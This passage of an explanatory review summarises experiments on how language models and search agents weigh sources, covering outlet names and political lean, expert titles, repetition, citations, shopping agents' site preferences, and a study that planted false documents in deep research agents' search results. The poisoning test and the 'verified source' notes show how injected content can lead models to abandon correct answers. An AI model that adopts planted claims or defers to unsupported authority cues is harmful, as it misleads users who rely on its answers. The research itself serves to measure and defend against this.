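Many of the tasks were also matters of taste. No fact settles which of two equivalent articles an editor should publish, and a prompt about journalistic standards gives the model a reason to consider the outlet's reputation. Models may also state preferences that differ from how they act. Because the experimenters supplied the texts, the results don't show whether a search agent would have found or opened either page. Testing that requires experiments on complete agents.

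The choice of models also limits these findings. The ten whose sizes are public have between 1.2 and 14.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and much more capable models have since appeared. The trend with size suggests that newer models may have stronger preferences, but these results don't show that they do.

### How much of a left lean comes from the outlet's name

Researchers have often reported that language models lean left, and one sign is that models recommend more articles from left-leaning outlets. But a model could do this either because it favours the articles' politics or because it treats the outlets as reliable.

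Khan and colleagues tested the effect of outlet names using real news from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read three articles, one from each group, and chose one to publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs and showed them in others. They also swapped the names between left and right, left and centre, or centre and right, leaving the articles unchanged. Telling the model to ignore its preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce the skew in its choices.

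Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Most models still selected right-leaning articles when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smallest models chose about equally among the three groups, as expected from their weak preferences in the earlier tests.

Khan and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the left-leaning skew comes from trust in certain sources "rather than the content itself". In the full paper, they say more cautiously that source preferences further enhance a skew against right-leaning perspectives, which leaves open the possibility that the text also has an effect.

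A similar experiment in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate the size of each effect. The researchers collected 1,340 pairs of AllSides articles from 2024, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning article on the same event. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a neutral question that both articles could answer. Each model then had to answer the question from the two articles and cite only the more relevant one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and repeated the experiment five times. Human reviewers checked 50 of the questions and judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of cases.

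Dai and colleagues measured lean with a citation preference index:

CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

GPT-4o scored 9.15, meaning that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one. This lean was consistent but modest. The table shows how it changed when the researchers removed or swapped the outlets' names.

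| Model | True names | No names | Exchanged names | Estimated share of the lean due to names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 65% |

The last column estimates the effect of the names by assuming that the lean is the sum of a text effect and a name effect. The name effect is added to the text effect when the names are true and subtracted from it when they are exchanged, so half the difference between the two scores is the name effect. For GPT-4o-mini, that is (6.81 + 0.74)/2, or about 3.8 of its 6.8 points. The same assumption predicts the score without names to within one point for every model, so it fits the data fairly well.

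By this estimate, outlet names account for more than half of the lean in four of the five models. Dai and colleagues conclude that swapping the names almost fully reverses the bias, but GPT-4o is an exception. It still cited the left-leaning text more often when that text carried a right-leaning outlet's name, and about two thirds of its lean came from the text.

Removing a name may not hide the outlet completely. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) found that programs trained only to predict an article's political bias also tend to predict its publisher, because they learn patterns typical of each source. Part of the apparent text effect could therefore be recognition of the outlet, though probably only a small part here. GPT-4o identified an article's political side correctly 64% of the time from the text alone, not far above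 the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 99.8% from the outlet's name alone. The text effect could also reflect clearer writing or more detail, which may be unrelated to politics.

The name effect may reflect outlets' reputations for accuracy rather than their politics. In the set used by Khan and colleagues, the left-leaning outlets include the *New York Times* and the Associated Press, while the right-leaning ones include Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*. A model that favoured outlets only for their reputation for accuracy would appear to lean left here. To separate this preference from a political one, researchers would need to pair left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records for accuracy.

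In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the choice of citation often made no difference to the answer. For example, CNN Business and Fox Business both report that the US economy added 216,000 jobs in December, but the cited outlet gets the credit and perhaps a visit. Six ordinary search methods, given the same articles with the true names, scored between −2.8 and 1.6. This suggests that the lean enters when the language model picks a citation rather than when a search engine ranks the pages.

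The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the outlet's name. GPT-4o's score was 24.4 for questions based only on the left-leaning article and −6.7 for questions based only on the right-leaning article, a difference of 31 points. Swapping the outlets' names under a neutral question moved the score by about 6.5 points. With right-leaning questions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama favoured right-leaning names, so neither model's preference for left-leaning names was fixed.

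### Political authors and the fit between name and argument

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises an experiment that found a stronger version of this dependence in newer models. Loi preregistered the study, meaning that he published the plan before collecting the data. He used six short arguments, one on each side of three issues: AI policy in the United States, Germany's constitutional limit on debt, and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Five chat models and one automatic evaluator rated each argument's strength from 0 to 1 when it was attributed to different political sources. Each rating came from a separate request, and 2,976 ratings were usable.

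OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.36 when the named source was CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.74 with CODEPINK and 0.72 with College Republicans. Naming College Republicans raised the score of only the first argument, whereas greater trust in that group overall should have raised both by a similar amount. A single ranking of sources, like the one that preference percentages produce, therefore can't describe this behaviour.

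Loi suggests that the models mark an argument down when its supposed author would be unlikely to make it. He says the experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the sources also differ in fame, credibility and specialist knowledge. GPT-4o showed little of the effect on any pair of sources tested, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol showed it on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. The study had no ratings without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the other name raised it.

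An earlier experiment by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, which Loi discusses, produced a more extreme result. A statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement with no author named, and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, so its rating reflected the author's presumed views rather than the statement itself.

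An unexpected author can be a good reason to give a claim more weight. In one of Loi's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's debt limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the named author was Christian Lindner, a politician known for strict budgets. The model inferred that the economic pressure must be severe if even he supported the change. Goldman makes a similar point about company-funded drug studies, where an unfavourable conclusion deserves extra notice. An unexpected author makes the conclusion more credible but doesn't strengthen the written argument. Loi's main complaint is that the models merge these two judgements.

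Some labels that sway people have almost no effect on models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. Labels attributed each comment to a human, an AI, or one with help from the other, and a control group saw no label. On a five-point scale, people rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average when the label named a human author and 2.40 with no label. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed with the label.

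These labels named a type of author, so the models had no well-known outlet to favour. The flaw was also visible in the comment itself. But a search agent comparing two pages about semaglutide often can't detect an error from the text alone, because a false trial figure can look as plausible as a true one.

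## Experiments on conflicting claims: institutions, popularity, repetition and expert titles

An early experiment by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested models on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, a model read one web paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, then answered. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or making its tone more neutral didn't make the model more likely to give that paragraph's answer, and sometimes made it less likely. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made it much more likely. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, seemed to rely mostly on relevance and to ignore many of the signs of credibility that people look for. They weren't shown the pages' addresses or dates, so the experiment tested features of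 the text and not the publisher's name. Later experiments put a source's name or rank beside each claim, and in most of them this changed the answers.

### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A model might favour a claim because the fact or its publisher appeared in its training data, so the researchers invented both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to an equally plausible alternative, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. With no source named, the models chose the altered version about half the time.

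In one pair, two tables describe a business owner called Sarah Kim and differ only in her birth date, which is October 1986 in one and August 1987 in the other. The researchers might attribute the first table to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the second to a social media account with a random name. They then ask the model when she was born, offer both dates as options, and record the probability it gives each. The other sources are newspapers with typical American titles and private individuals with common names. The researchers dropped any name with a Wikipedia page.

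Their measure, source preference, is the change in an answer's probability when the sources are added:

SP = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model tends to favour whichever table comes first, and gives the 1986 date a probability of 70% when no source is named. If that rises to 78% when the 1986 date is attributed to the registry and the other date to a social media user, the source preference is 8 percentage points. Subtracting the 70% baseline removes the effect of table order. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

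All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual. Each model was also consistent, so one that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals always preferred government to individuals. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the answer letters with numbers.

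The order is sensible for these questions, because a civil registry records births and a stranger on social media has no obvious way of knowing Sarah Kim's birthday. The researchers matched each invented agency to its subject, so the models never had to decide whether to believe a government about something outside its remit or something it had reason to hide.

The preference may even be too weak. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, attributing a claim to a government agency moved the probability by 29.6 points when the competing claim had no named source, but by only 3.4 points when the competing claim came from a social media user. A model that started at 50% would then give the registry's date a probability of about 53%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 89% if the registry is right 95% of the time and the user 70%. Part of the shortfall may come from models that choose largely by position, since those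 models tended to show weaker source preferences.

In a further test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which is the best response when two equally plausible tables have no source. Only one model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, gave that option more than half of the probability. The smallest Gemma model gave it 1.3%. The models still showed consistent source preferences with this option available, so forcing a choice doesn't fully explain the hierarchy.

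In the second, the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 195 combinations of model and source pair, the models usually stated a stronger preference than they showed when resolving a conflict. In 38 of these combinations, the stated preference favored the opposite source. A model's stated preference is therefore an unreliable way to predict which source it will favor when sources conflict.

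### Circulation and followers

Schuster and colleagues next gave sources of the same type different levels of popularity. One newspaper had a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and the other 25,000 to 600,000. One social media account had fewer than 100 followers and the other at least 1,000. All the models tended to believe the more popular source.

To check whether the models were simply drawn to large numbers, the researchers kept the numbers but labelled them "Article ID" instead of "circulation", and the preference disappeared. The result for followers is more uniform than that of Khan and colleagues, who found that some models preferred sources with fewer followers. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so neither shows how models in general treat a large following.

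High circulation is weak evidence of accuracy, since a large newspaper can usually afford more reporters and has more readers to notice mistakes. Follower counts are even weaker evidence, since someone with 50,000 followers is no more likely than someone with 50 to know when a particular business owner was born. Most models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the person or company in question, which is easier to defend because a local reporter is better placed to check the facts.

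### Repetition and majorities

If two social media users contradict one government agency, a model might choose the users' answer because there are two of them, or because their claim takes up more of the text. Schuster and colleagues separated these explanations with three versions of the same conflict. In each version, the government agency's answer appeared in one table.

In the first version, two different users gave the opposite answer in separate tables. In the second, the same user's table appeared twice. In the third, the opposite answer appeared in one table, with both users named above it. The table below shows how many percentage points each version shifted the models' source preference, compared with one user against one agency.

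| | Opposing answer appears in one table | Opposing answer appears in two tables |
|---|---|---|
| One user named | Starting point | 30.0 |
| Two users named | 6.2 | 33.9 |

The models responded more to the number of tables than to the number of users, nearly the opposite of what a reader who cared only about evidence would do. Showing one user's table twice adds no evidence, but it moved the models by 30 points. Adding a second user without repeating the table moved them by only about 6 points, although a second user might add some evidence even without a separate table. All 13 models preferred the social media answer when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same account. When two users shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's answer.

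A model can sometimes be right to trust two independent users over an agency, if the users are accurate enough. But however accurate the users are, the model isn't justified in giving a claim repeated by one person almost as much weight as the same claim made by two people.

Repetition also mostly overcame the models' preference for information with a source. Models that had favoured an attributed table over an unattributed one switched when the unattributed table appeared twice. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, which suggests that source names still had some influence against it. Statements also seem more accurate to people who have encountered them before, a tendency known as the illusory truth effect. Telling the models to ignore repetition and assess credibility weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Retraining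 one small model worked better.

This is clearly a practical risk for search agents, but the experiment doesn't show how large it is. A product can easily delete an exact copy of a table before the model reads it. The twenty clinics that borrowed one another's line about stopping semaglutide would each phrase it differently, and this experiment didn't test rewordings. The models also had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, which might have helped them notice that both tables came from one account.

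### What a professor's word does to an answer

In the same study, putting "Dr." or "Prof." before one person's name and "Mr." or "Ms." before the other's made most models only slightly more likely to favour the academic's claim. A small effect is roughly justified, because a doctorate doesn't make someone more reliable about a person's date of birth. A title should matter when the question falls within the holder's field.

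In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an added line saying that a person of a given rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option. Each of four ranks endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once. In medicine, the ranks were first-year medical student, third-year student, chief medical resident and board-certified physician. In algebra, they ran from high-school student to professor. The line gave no reasons, so only the rank could make one endorsement more persuasive than another.

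Endorsements generally affected accuracy more as the endorser's rank rose, raising it when they were right and lowering it when they were wrong. The effect was clearest in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 series on MedQA, a set of questions based on medical licensing exams.

| Who endorses an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer is right | Accuracy when the endorsed answer is wrong |
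|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% | 54% |
| First-year medical student | 42% | 52% |
| Third-year medical student | 49% | 51% |
| Chief medical resident | 66% | 45% |
| Board-certified physician | 92% | 19% |

The researchers also measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option and high when it spreads it around. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student raised this model's entropy by 0.13, while one from the physician lowered it by 0.26, meaning that the model became more certain as it became less accurate. In an answer to a patient, that certainty could hide that the model had switched away from a better initial answer.

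This pattern, which Mammen and colleagues call authority bias, isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment gave every rank as many wrong endorsements as right ones, but real physicians are right more than half the time. By the figures in the table, the physician's endorsement improves the model's average accuracy as long as the physician is right at least 48% of the time. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would score about 85%, compared with 54% on its own. Always copying that physician would score 90%.

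The results for students are harder to justify. A first-year student's endorsement lowered this model's accuracy by 13 points even when the student was right. The model seems to have treated the student's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer, which would make sense only if students did worse than random guessing. A search agent with the same habit could reject a correct statement because it appeared on a student's blog.

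The pattern also has exceptions. On algebra, Llama 3.1 gained 3 points from a professor's endorsement whether the professor was right or wrong. One Qwen model scored above its usual accuracy even with wrong endorsements, although the gain shrank as the endorser's rank rose. The algebra results are hard to interpret because the researchers read each model's choice from the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting it work through the problem. Without endorsements, the models answered 18% to 36% of these questions correctly, and a model that is close to guessing has good reason to follow a professor's endorsement. Because the models didn't work through the problems, the results also don't show whether a model that had first solved one would still follow a wrong endorsement.

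### Newer models and the word "verified"

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) describes a similar test on eight models, some of them much more capable, which could answer in their own words. The researchers took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, adding the note turned 45% to 88% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers, so not all capable models behave this way.

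The tests on the five open-weight models also varied how authoritative the note sounded. The hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" wording changed the most, although the two wordings in between didn't always fall in order of authority. Since every note named the same wrong answer, the difference must come from the wording.

Most models deferred more to the verified source than to a user who claimed to be an expert and endorsed the same wrong answer. In three of the open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra found that deference to sources and agreement with users depend on partly separate patterns of internal activity. Removing one pattern mostly left the other behaviour in place. Developers already train models not to agree with users too readily, but models trained this way may therefore still defer to web pages.

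How much the word "verified" should count depends on who wrote it. A model has good reason to rely on the label if a developer's own system checks documents and adds it, but anyone can type the word on the open web. The note in this experiment named no source and described no check, so it was a poor reason for the model to abandon a correct answer.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tests several such features together, but on only one model. The model answered questions after seeing a note that endorsed a wrong option, supposedly written during a group session. Without a note, its error rate was 0.9%. A hesitant note from another participant, placed after the answer options, raised the rate to 6.6%. An assertive note from the session's organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%. When the organiser's note came before the question and included a false explanation, it reached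 90%.

With everything else held fixed, an authority's signature added about 10 points to the error rate when the note gave no reason and about 25 when it did. A confident tone added more, 16 and 27 points. The error rate was almost the same whether the authority was the organiser or a named professor of the subject. A professor should know more about the subject, but an organiser might have the answer key. The effect of tone is harder to justify than the effect of authority, because a writer can sound confident about anything.

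Models are also poor at recognizing when a text uses an expert's title in place of evidence. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six leading models to find passages in 50 news articles that could exploit readers' biases. Trained annotators found authority bias, meaning a credential used in place of evidence, in 19 of the articles, while the models reported it in 30 on average. The models often flagged passages that merely quoted an expert, which is ordinary reporting when the article also gives the evidence. Telling a model to beware of authority could therefore lead it to discount good sources along with bad ones.

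### Authority set against the quality of evidence

The experiments with endorsements gave the models little information beyond a name or a rank. A page about a drug normally reports a study too, and a strong study from an obscure source can be better evidence than a weak one from a famous institution. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied both the source and the strength of the evidence. The four sources were an anonymous Reddit user, a registered dietitian, a professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins University and the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomised trial of 8,200 that three laboratories had replicated.

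Each of four models first rated its agreement with 12 health statements on a seven-point scale, then wrote a claim contradicting its position. The researchers attributed that claim to one of the sources, gave it one of the levels of evidence, and asked the model to rate the statement again. Four of the statements were plainly false, such as one saying that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four took a reasonable point too far, for example by saying that walking more than 7,500 steps a day brings no further benefit.

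The main measure is trust elasticity:

TE = (movement towards the source's claim) / (authority level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4. The models were hardest to persuade on the plainly false statements, with average elasticity between 0.02 and 0.26. They were easier to persuade on the others, and Llama 3.3 moved the most.

The division makes persuasion by prominent sources look small. A two-point move gives an elasticity of 2 when the source is a Reddit user with a pilot study, but only 0.125 when it is the WHO with a large trial. Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune to persuasion on the plainly false statements, but their appendix reports that average ratings moved one to two points towards those statements when the WHO was the source, a noticeable change on a seven-point scale.

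On the statements that went too far, agreement fell as the source's authority rose, by about three points in Llama when the source was the WHO. The source was arguing against these statements, so the models were moving towards its position. The appendix calls this backfire, a term that would mean the source's authority had made the models resist it. The main results, which correct for direction, show no consistent backfire. Average movement went against the source in only five of the 48 combinations of model and statement, and only slightly in each.

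The researchers also tested whether a more prestigious source makes up for weak evidence. For each statement, they made eight comparisons between a low-ranking and a high-ranking source, both citing one of the two weaker kinds of study. On ten of the 12 statements, the high-ranking source shifted GPT-4o's position more in at least six of the eight comparisons. Llama was easier to persuade overall but less sensitive to rank. Grok-3's position shifted on the statements about fasting, ketogenic diets and step counts, but the high-ranking source never shifted it more than the low-ranking one.

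Giving the WHO more weight than a Reddit user is reasonable even when both cite the same small study, because the WHO is more likely to have read it properly. Moving away from an overstatement is also an improvement, whoever prompts it. But a report that the WHO now believes something plainly false, such as that 5G damages DNA, is more likely to be fabricated than real, so a careful reader would doubt the attribution before changing their mind about 5G. The models had no way to look this up, but a search agent could check the WHO's own site.

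### Roles and famous names

Models don't defer to scientists on every subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people and models rated the credibility of vague New-Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People gave the scientist an average of 4.34 on a seven-point scale and the spiritual leader 3.69. Models rated the spiritual leader higher in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt format, and rated the two about equally in the other two.

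The study repeated the test with equally empty statements that used the vocabulary of physics. The spiritual leader's ratings fell by 0.4 to 4.6 points, while the scientist's rose slightly in most cases. The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the style of the statement, although neither role makes an empty statement more likely to be true. Similarly, the models Loi tested gave lower ratings to political arguments that didn't fit their supposed authors. Models might also rate a page about "cleansing" a drug from the body more highly if it carried a wellness author's name.

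There is little evidence on famous individuals. Schuster and colleagues deliberately excluded recognisable people, and most other experiments use a rank or job title. The closest test is *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), in which language models simulated readers reacting to posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Each post appeared once with and once without the leader's name.

Naming the leader lowered support in all three cases. On a scale where support counts as 1 and rejection as −1, the average fell by 0.10 for Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal. Between 65% and 70% of responses stayed in the same category. Fame didn't add credibility here, but party leaders have many opponents, and a model playing a voter may be imitating how voters react. The test also measured agreement with political messages rather than belief in facts, so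 it can't show whether a model would accept a celebrated surgeon's false claim about semaglutide more readily than an unknown doctor's.

A famous person's reliability depends heavily on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Ranking an individual above a newspaper was sensible in that case, and a fixed order that always put newspapers above individuals would have got it wrong. A good test would attribute the same claim to a famous expert, a famous person from another field and an unknown expert. A model that followed fame rather than expertise would believe the first two about equally.

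### Cited papers and prestigious journals

Health pages often cite studies to support their claims, and a model may not open those studies to check. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested how a citation alone affects models' responses to a claim. The researchers paired true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real or invented citations, each giving an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. Another model judged whether each of seven models had responded correctly.

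On average, adding a citation of either kind increased errors in all seven models. Errors rose most when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. GPT-5.4 mini's error rate on true claims rose from 18% to 37%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 32% to 47%. DeepSeek V3.2's rose by only 3 percentage points.

The citations seem to have made some models less likely to accept any claim, true or false, although the researchers interpret this result as a failure under pressure from authority. A model that deferred to citations would accept more of both kinds of claim, but Claude, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones. Some doubt was reasonable because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a medical statement might cite a law journal. But real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

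The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. The researchers sorted the venues for the invented citations into four tiers using published rankings, and each model's error rate varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, with no steady rise or fall. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, models choosing between equivalent papers strongly favoured those from more highly cited journals. A famous journal's name may help a paper get chosen without making models more likely to accept its claim. Ignoring prestige is correct for invented citations, because attributing a nonexistent paper to *Nature* doesn't make it better evidence.

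There is little evidence on whether a paper's citation count affects whether models accept its claims. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models writing reference lists strongly favoured papers that were already highly cited, along with recent papers and papers from prestigious venues. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) also reports a bias towards popular papers, in citations that models wrote for one series of computer science conferences. But listing a paper doesn't require accepting its claims. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, so a well-known paper can be a fair choice for a reference list even if later work has disproved it. None of these experiments kept a claim fixed and changed only the number of citations beside it.

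## Experiments with complete search agents

In most of the experiments above, researchers supplied the texts. A complete search agent finds its own, and real pages differ in content as well as source name, so the name might matter less. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with live searches by 12 agent models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen.

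### Comparing items that agents found themselves

The researchers used 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers. For each request, the agent wrote a query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. It could select any number of results to show the user, or try another query. It couldn't open the pages.

An agent might select Walmart often because Walmart's products fit the requests better or appear higher in the list. Song and colleagues controlled for both. They broke each request into requirements, such as the type of product, a washable fabric and a price under $50. Another model then read each result with the site's name and address removed, and judged which requirements it met. The researchers compared two items only if they came from different sites, appeared in the same list and met exactly the same requirements.

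Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had found that an item's position strongly affects what shopping agents choose, and that the effect differs from model to model. Song and colleagues therefore controlled for position by rotating the items in each list so that each item appeared once in every position. A list of eight results took eight runs. For each position, the researchers checked whether the agent selected the Walmart item when it was there and whether it selected the eBay item when that was there. If the agent selected only one of the two, that item's site won the comparison. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

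A site's average margin over its rivals would depend on which rivals it happened to meet. To correct for this, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of many pairwise contests into one strength for each competitor. In the version they used, the chances of the three outcomes are in this ratio:

only A selected : only B selected : tie = a : b : ν√(ab)

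Here a and b are the strengths of the two sites, and ν sets how common ties are. A computer finds the values that best fit all the comparisons, scaled so that an average site has a strength of 1. A site's preference score is its chance of beating an average site minus its chance of losing to one:

score = (a − 1) / (a + 1 + ν√a)

In a made-up example, a hotel site has a strength of 2.25 and ν is 3. Against an average site, its wins, losses and ties are in the ratio 2.25 to 1 to 4.5. It therefore wins 29% of the comparisons, loses 13% and ties 58%, which gives it a score of 16 percentage points. Suppose a small site appears only beside the hotel site and wins as often as it loses. Its average margin is zero, but the model gives it the same strength and score as the hotel site because it matched a strong rival.

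Song and colleagues call a site preferred if its score is reliably above zero and dispreferred if it is reliably below. They label the rest neutral, meaning only that the data don't show a preference either way.

### Shared likes and dislikes

For all three kinds of request, every model preferred some sites and avoided others. The researchers looked most closely at the four most frequent sites for each kind, which gives 144 combinations of model and site. In 110 of them, the model clearly favoured or avoided the site. The median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones.

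| Site | Request | Lowest score among the 12 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium, a blogging site | Papers | −26 | −5 |

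The models mostly agreed. Ten of them preferred Booking.com and none avoided it, while half avoided Expedia and none preferred it. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Amazon was an exception, which GPT-5.4-nano avoided and the other 11 models preferred. A hotel or shop that one company's assistant passes over is therefore likely to do badly with other assistants too. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, much as Khan and colleagues found for larger models.

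Some of these preferences are sensible. A blog post about a paper isn't the paper the user asked for, and a hotel's Facebook page is a poor place to compare rooms. The requirements described the item rather than the page's usefulness, so matching didn't remove these differences. Favouring Booking.com over Expedia is harder to justify because both are booking sites, although their snippets might differ in clarity or detail.

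The preferences also partly follow quality. Among each model's 20 most frequent sites, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher scores. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers, where 1 is a perfect match. A site's name therefore gives some information about its items. But the scores come from items that met the same requirements, so a site's average quality should matter only where the snippets leave something out.

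### When the better item comes from a disfavoured site

Favouring one of two equally good items does the user little harm. Song and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of items that met the same requirements, except for one that only the better item met. They counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

The agents chose the worse of two items 19% of the time when both came from neutral sites, 68% when the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a dispreferred site, and 2% when the better item came from the preferred site. These figures are medians across models and kinds of request.

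Coming from a dispreferred site generally hurt an item more than coming from a preferred site helped it. For products, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the worse item 30% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a neutral site. It chose the worse item 78% of the time when that item came from a neutral site and the better one came from a dispreferred site.

"Worse" here means that the title and snippet showed the item meeting one fewer requirement, though the item itself may have met it. In a related test, an agent chose between Star Wars shirts on eBay and at Walmart for a user who wanted to pay less than $50. Neither snippet gave a price, and the agent chose Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing". That is a fair guess about one product, but an agent that always guesses this way will rarely pick the smaller shop. When the researchers added the same suitable price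 to both items in such pairs, the preference shrank in all five models they tested. An agent that could open the pages might have found the price, so the 68% figure could overstate the problem for such agents.

### Hiding and swapping the addresses

Song and colleagues tested whether the agents responded to the site's name or to something else on the page, which matching items on their requirements doesn't show. They showed 11 of the models the same lists with all site names and addresses hidden, then restored them. Restoring the names and addresses raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

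These shifts are much smaller than the typical scores of +15 and −18 for the most frequent sites. Much of the preference for those sites probably comes from the snippets' content, or from a model recognising a site by its style.

The researchers also ran a label swap on pairs of matched items, exchanging the addresses of a preferred and a dispreferred site and asking the agent to choose one item. All 12 models chose the same item more often under the preferred site's address, for every kind of request. The increase was 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, although three of the hotel results could be due to chance. As in earlier label swaps, these effects look so large partly because the agent had to choose one item, whereas in the live searches it could select both.

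These results confirm that names affect how agents choose among items they find themselves. However, the results concern what agents recommend, not which factual claims they accept.

### One false document in a long investigation

For the patient asking about semaglutide, a false claim that looks well sourced is more dangerous than a bias between shops. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how deep research systems handle such claims in 100 research tasks. For each task, the researchers prepared documents supporting one conclusion that they had confirmed was false by checking authoritative records. In a chemistry task, for example, the false conclusion was that a modelling program had a new setting, which doesn't exist, that solved the user's problem. The researchers added the documents to the agents' search results without publishing them.

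The experiments covered two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just quoted, doubted or refuted it. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when a false document was present, compared with none when it was absent.

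Further documents had little effect on adoption, which peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, a second copy of a claim had a large effect, but those models were also shown an opposing claim. Some of the false conclusions here concerned things that don't exist, such as a made-up setting, and few web pages would contradict a claim of that kind. To reject it, the agent would have to notice that no other source mentioned it.

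The researchers then varied the documents and their place in the work, using up to three documents per task.

| What varied | Average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Standing of the named institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style of the document | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
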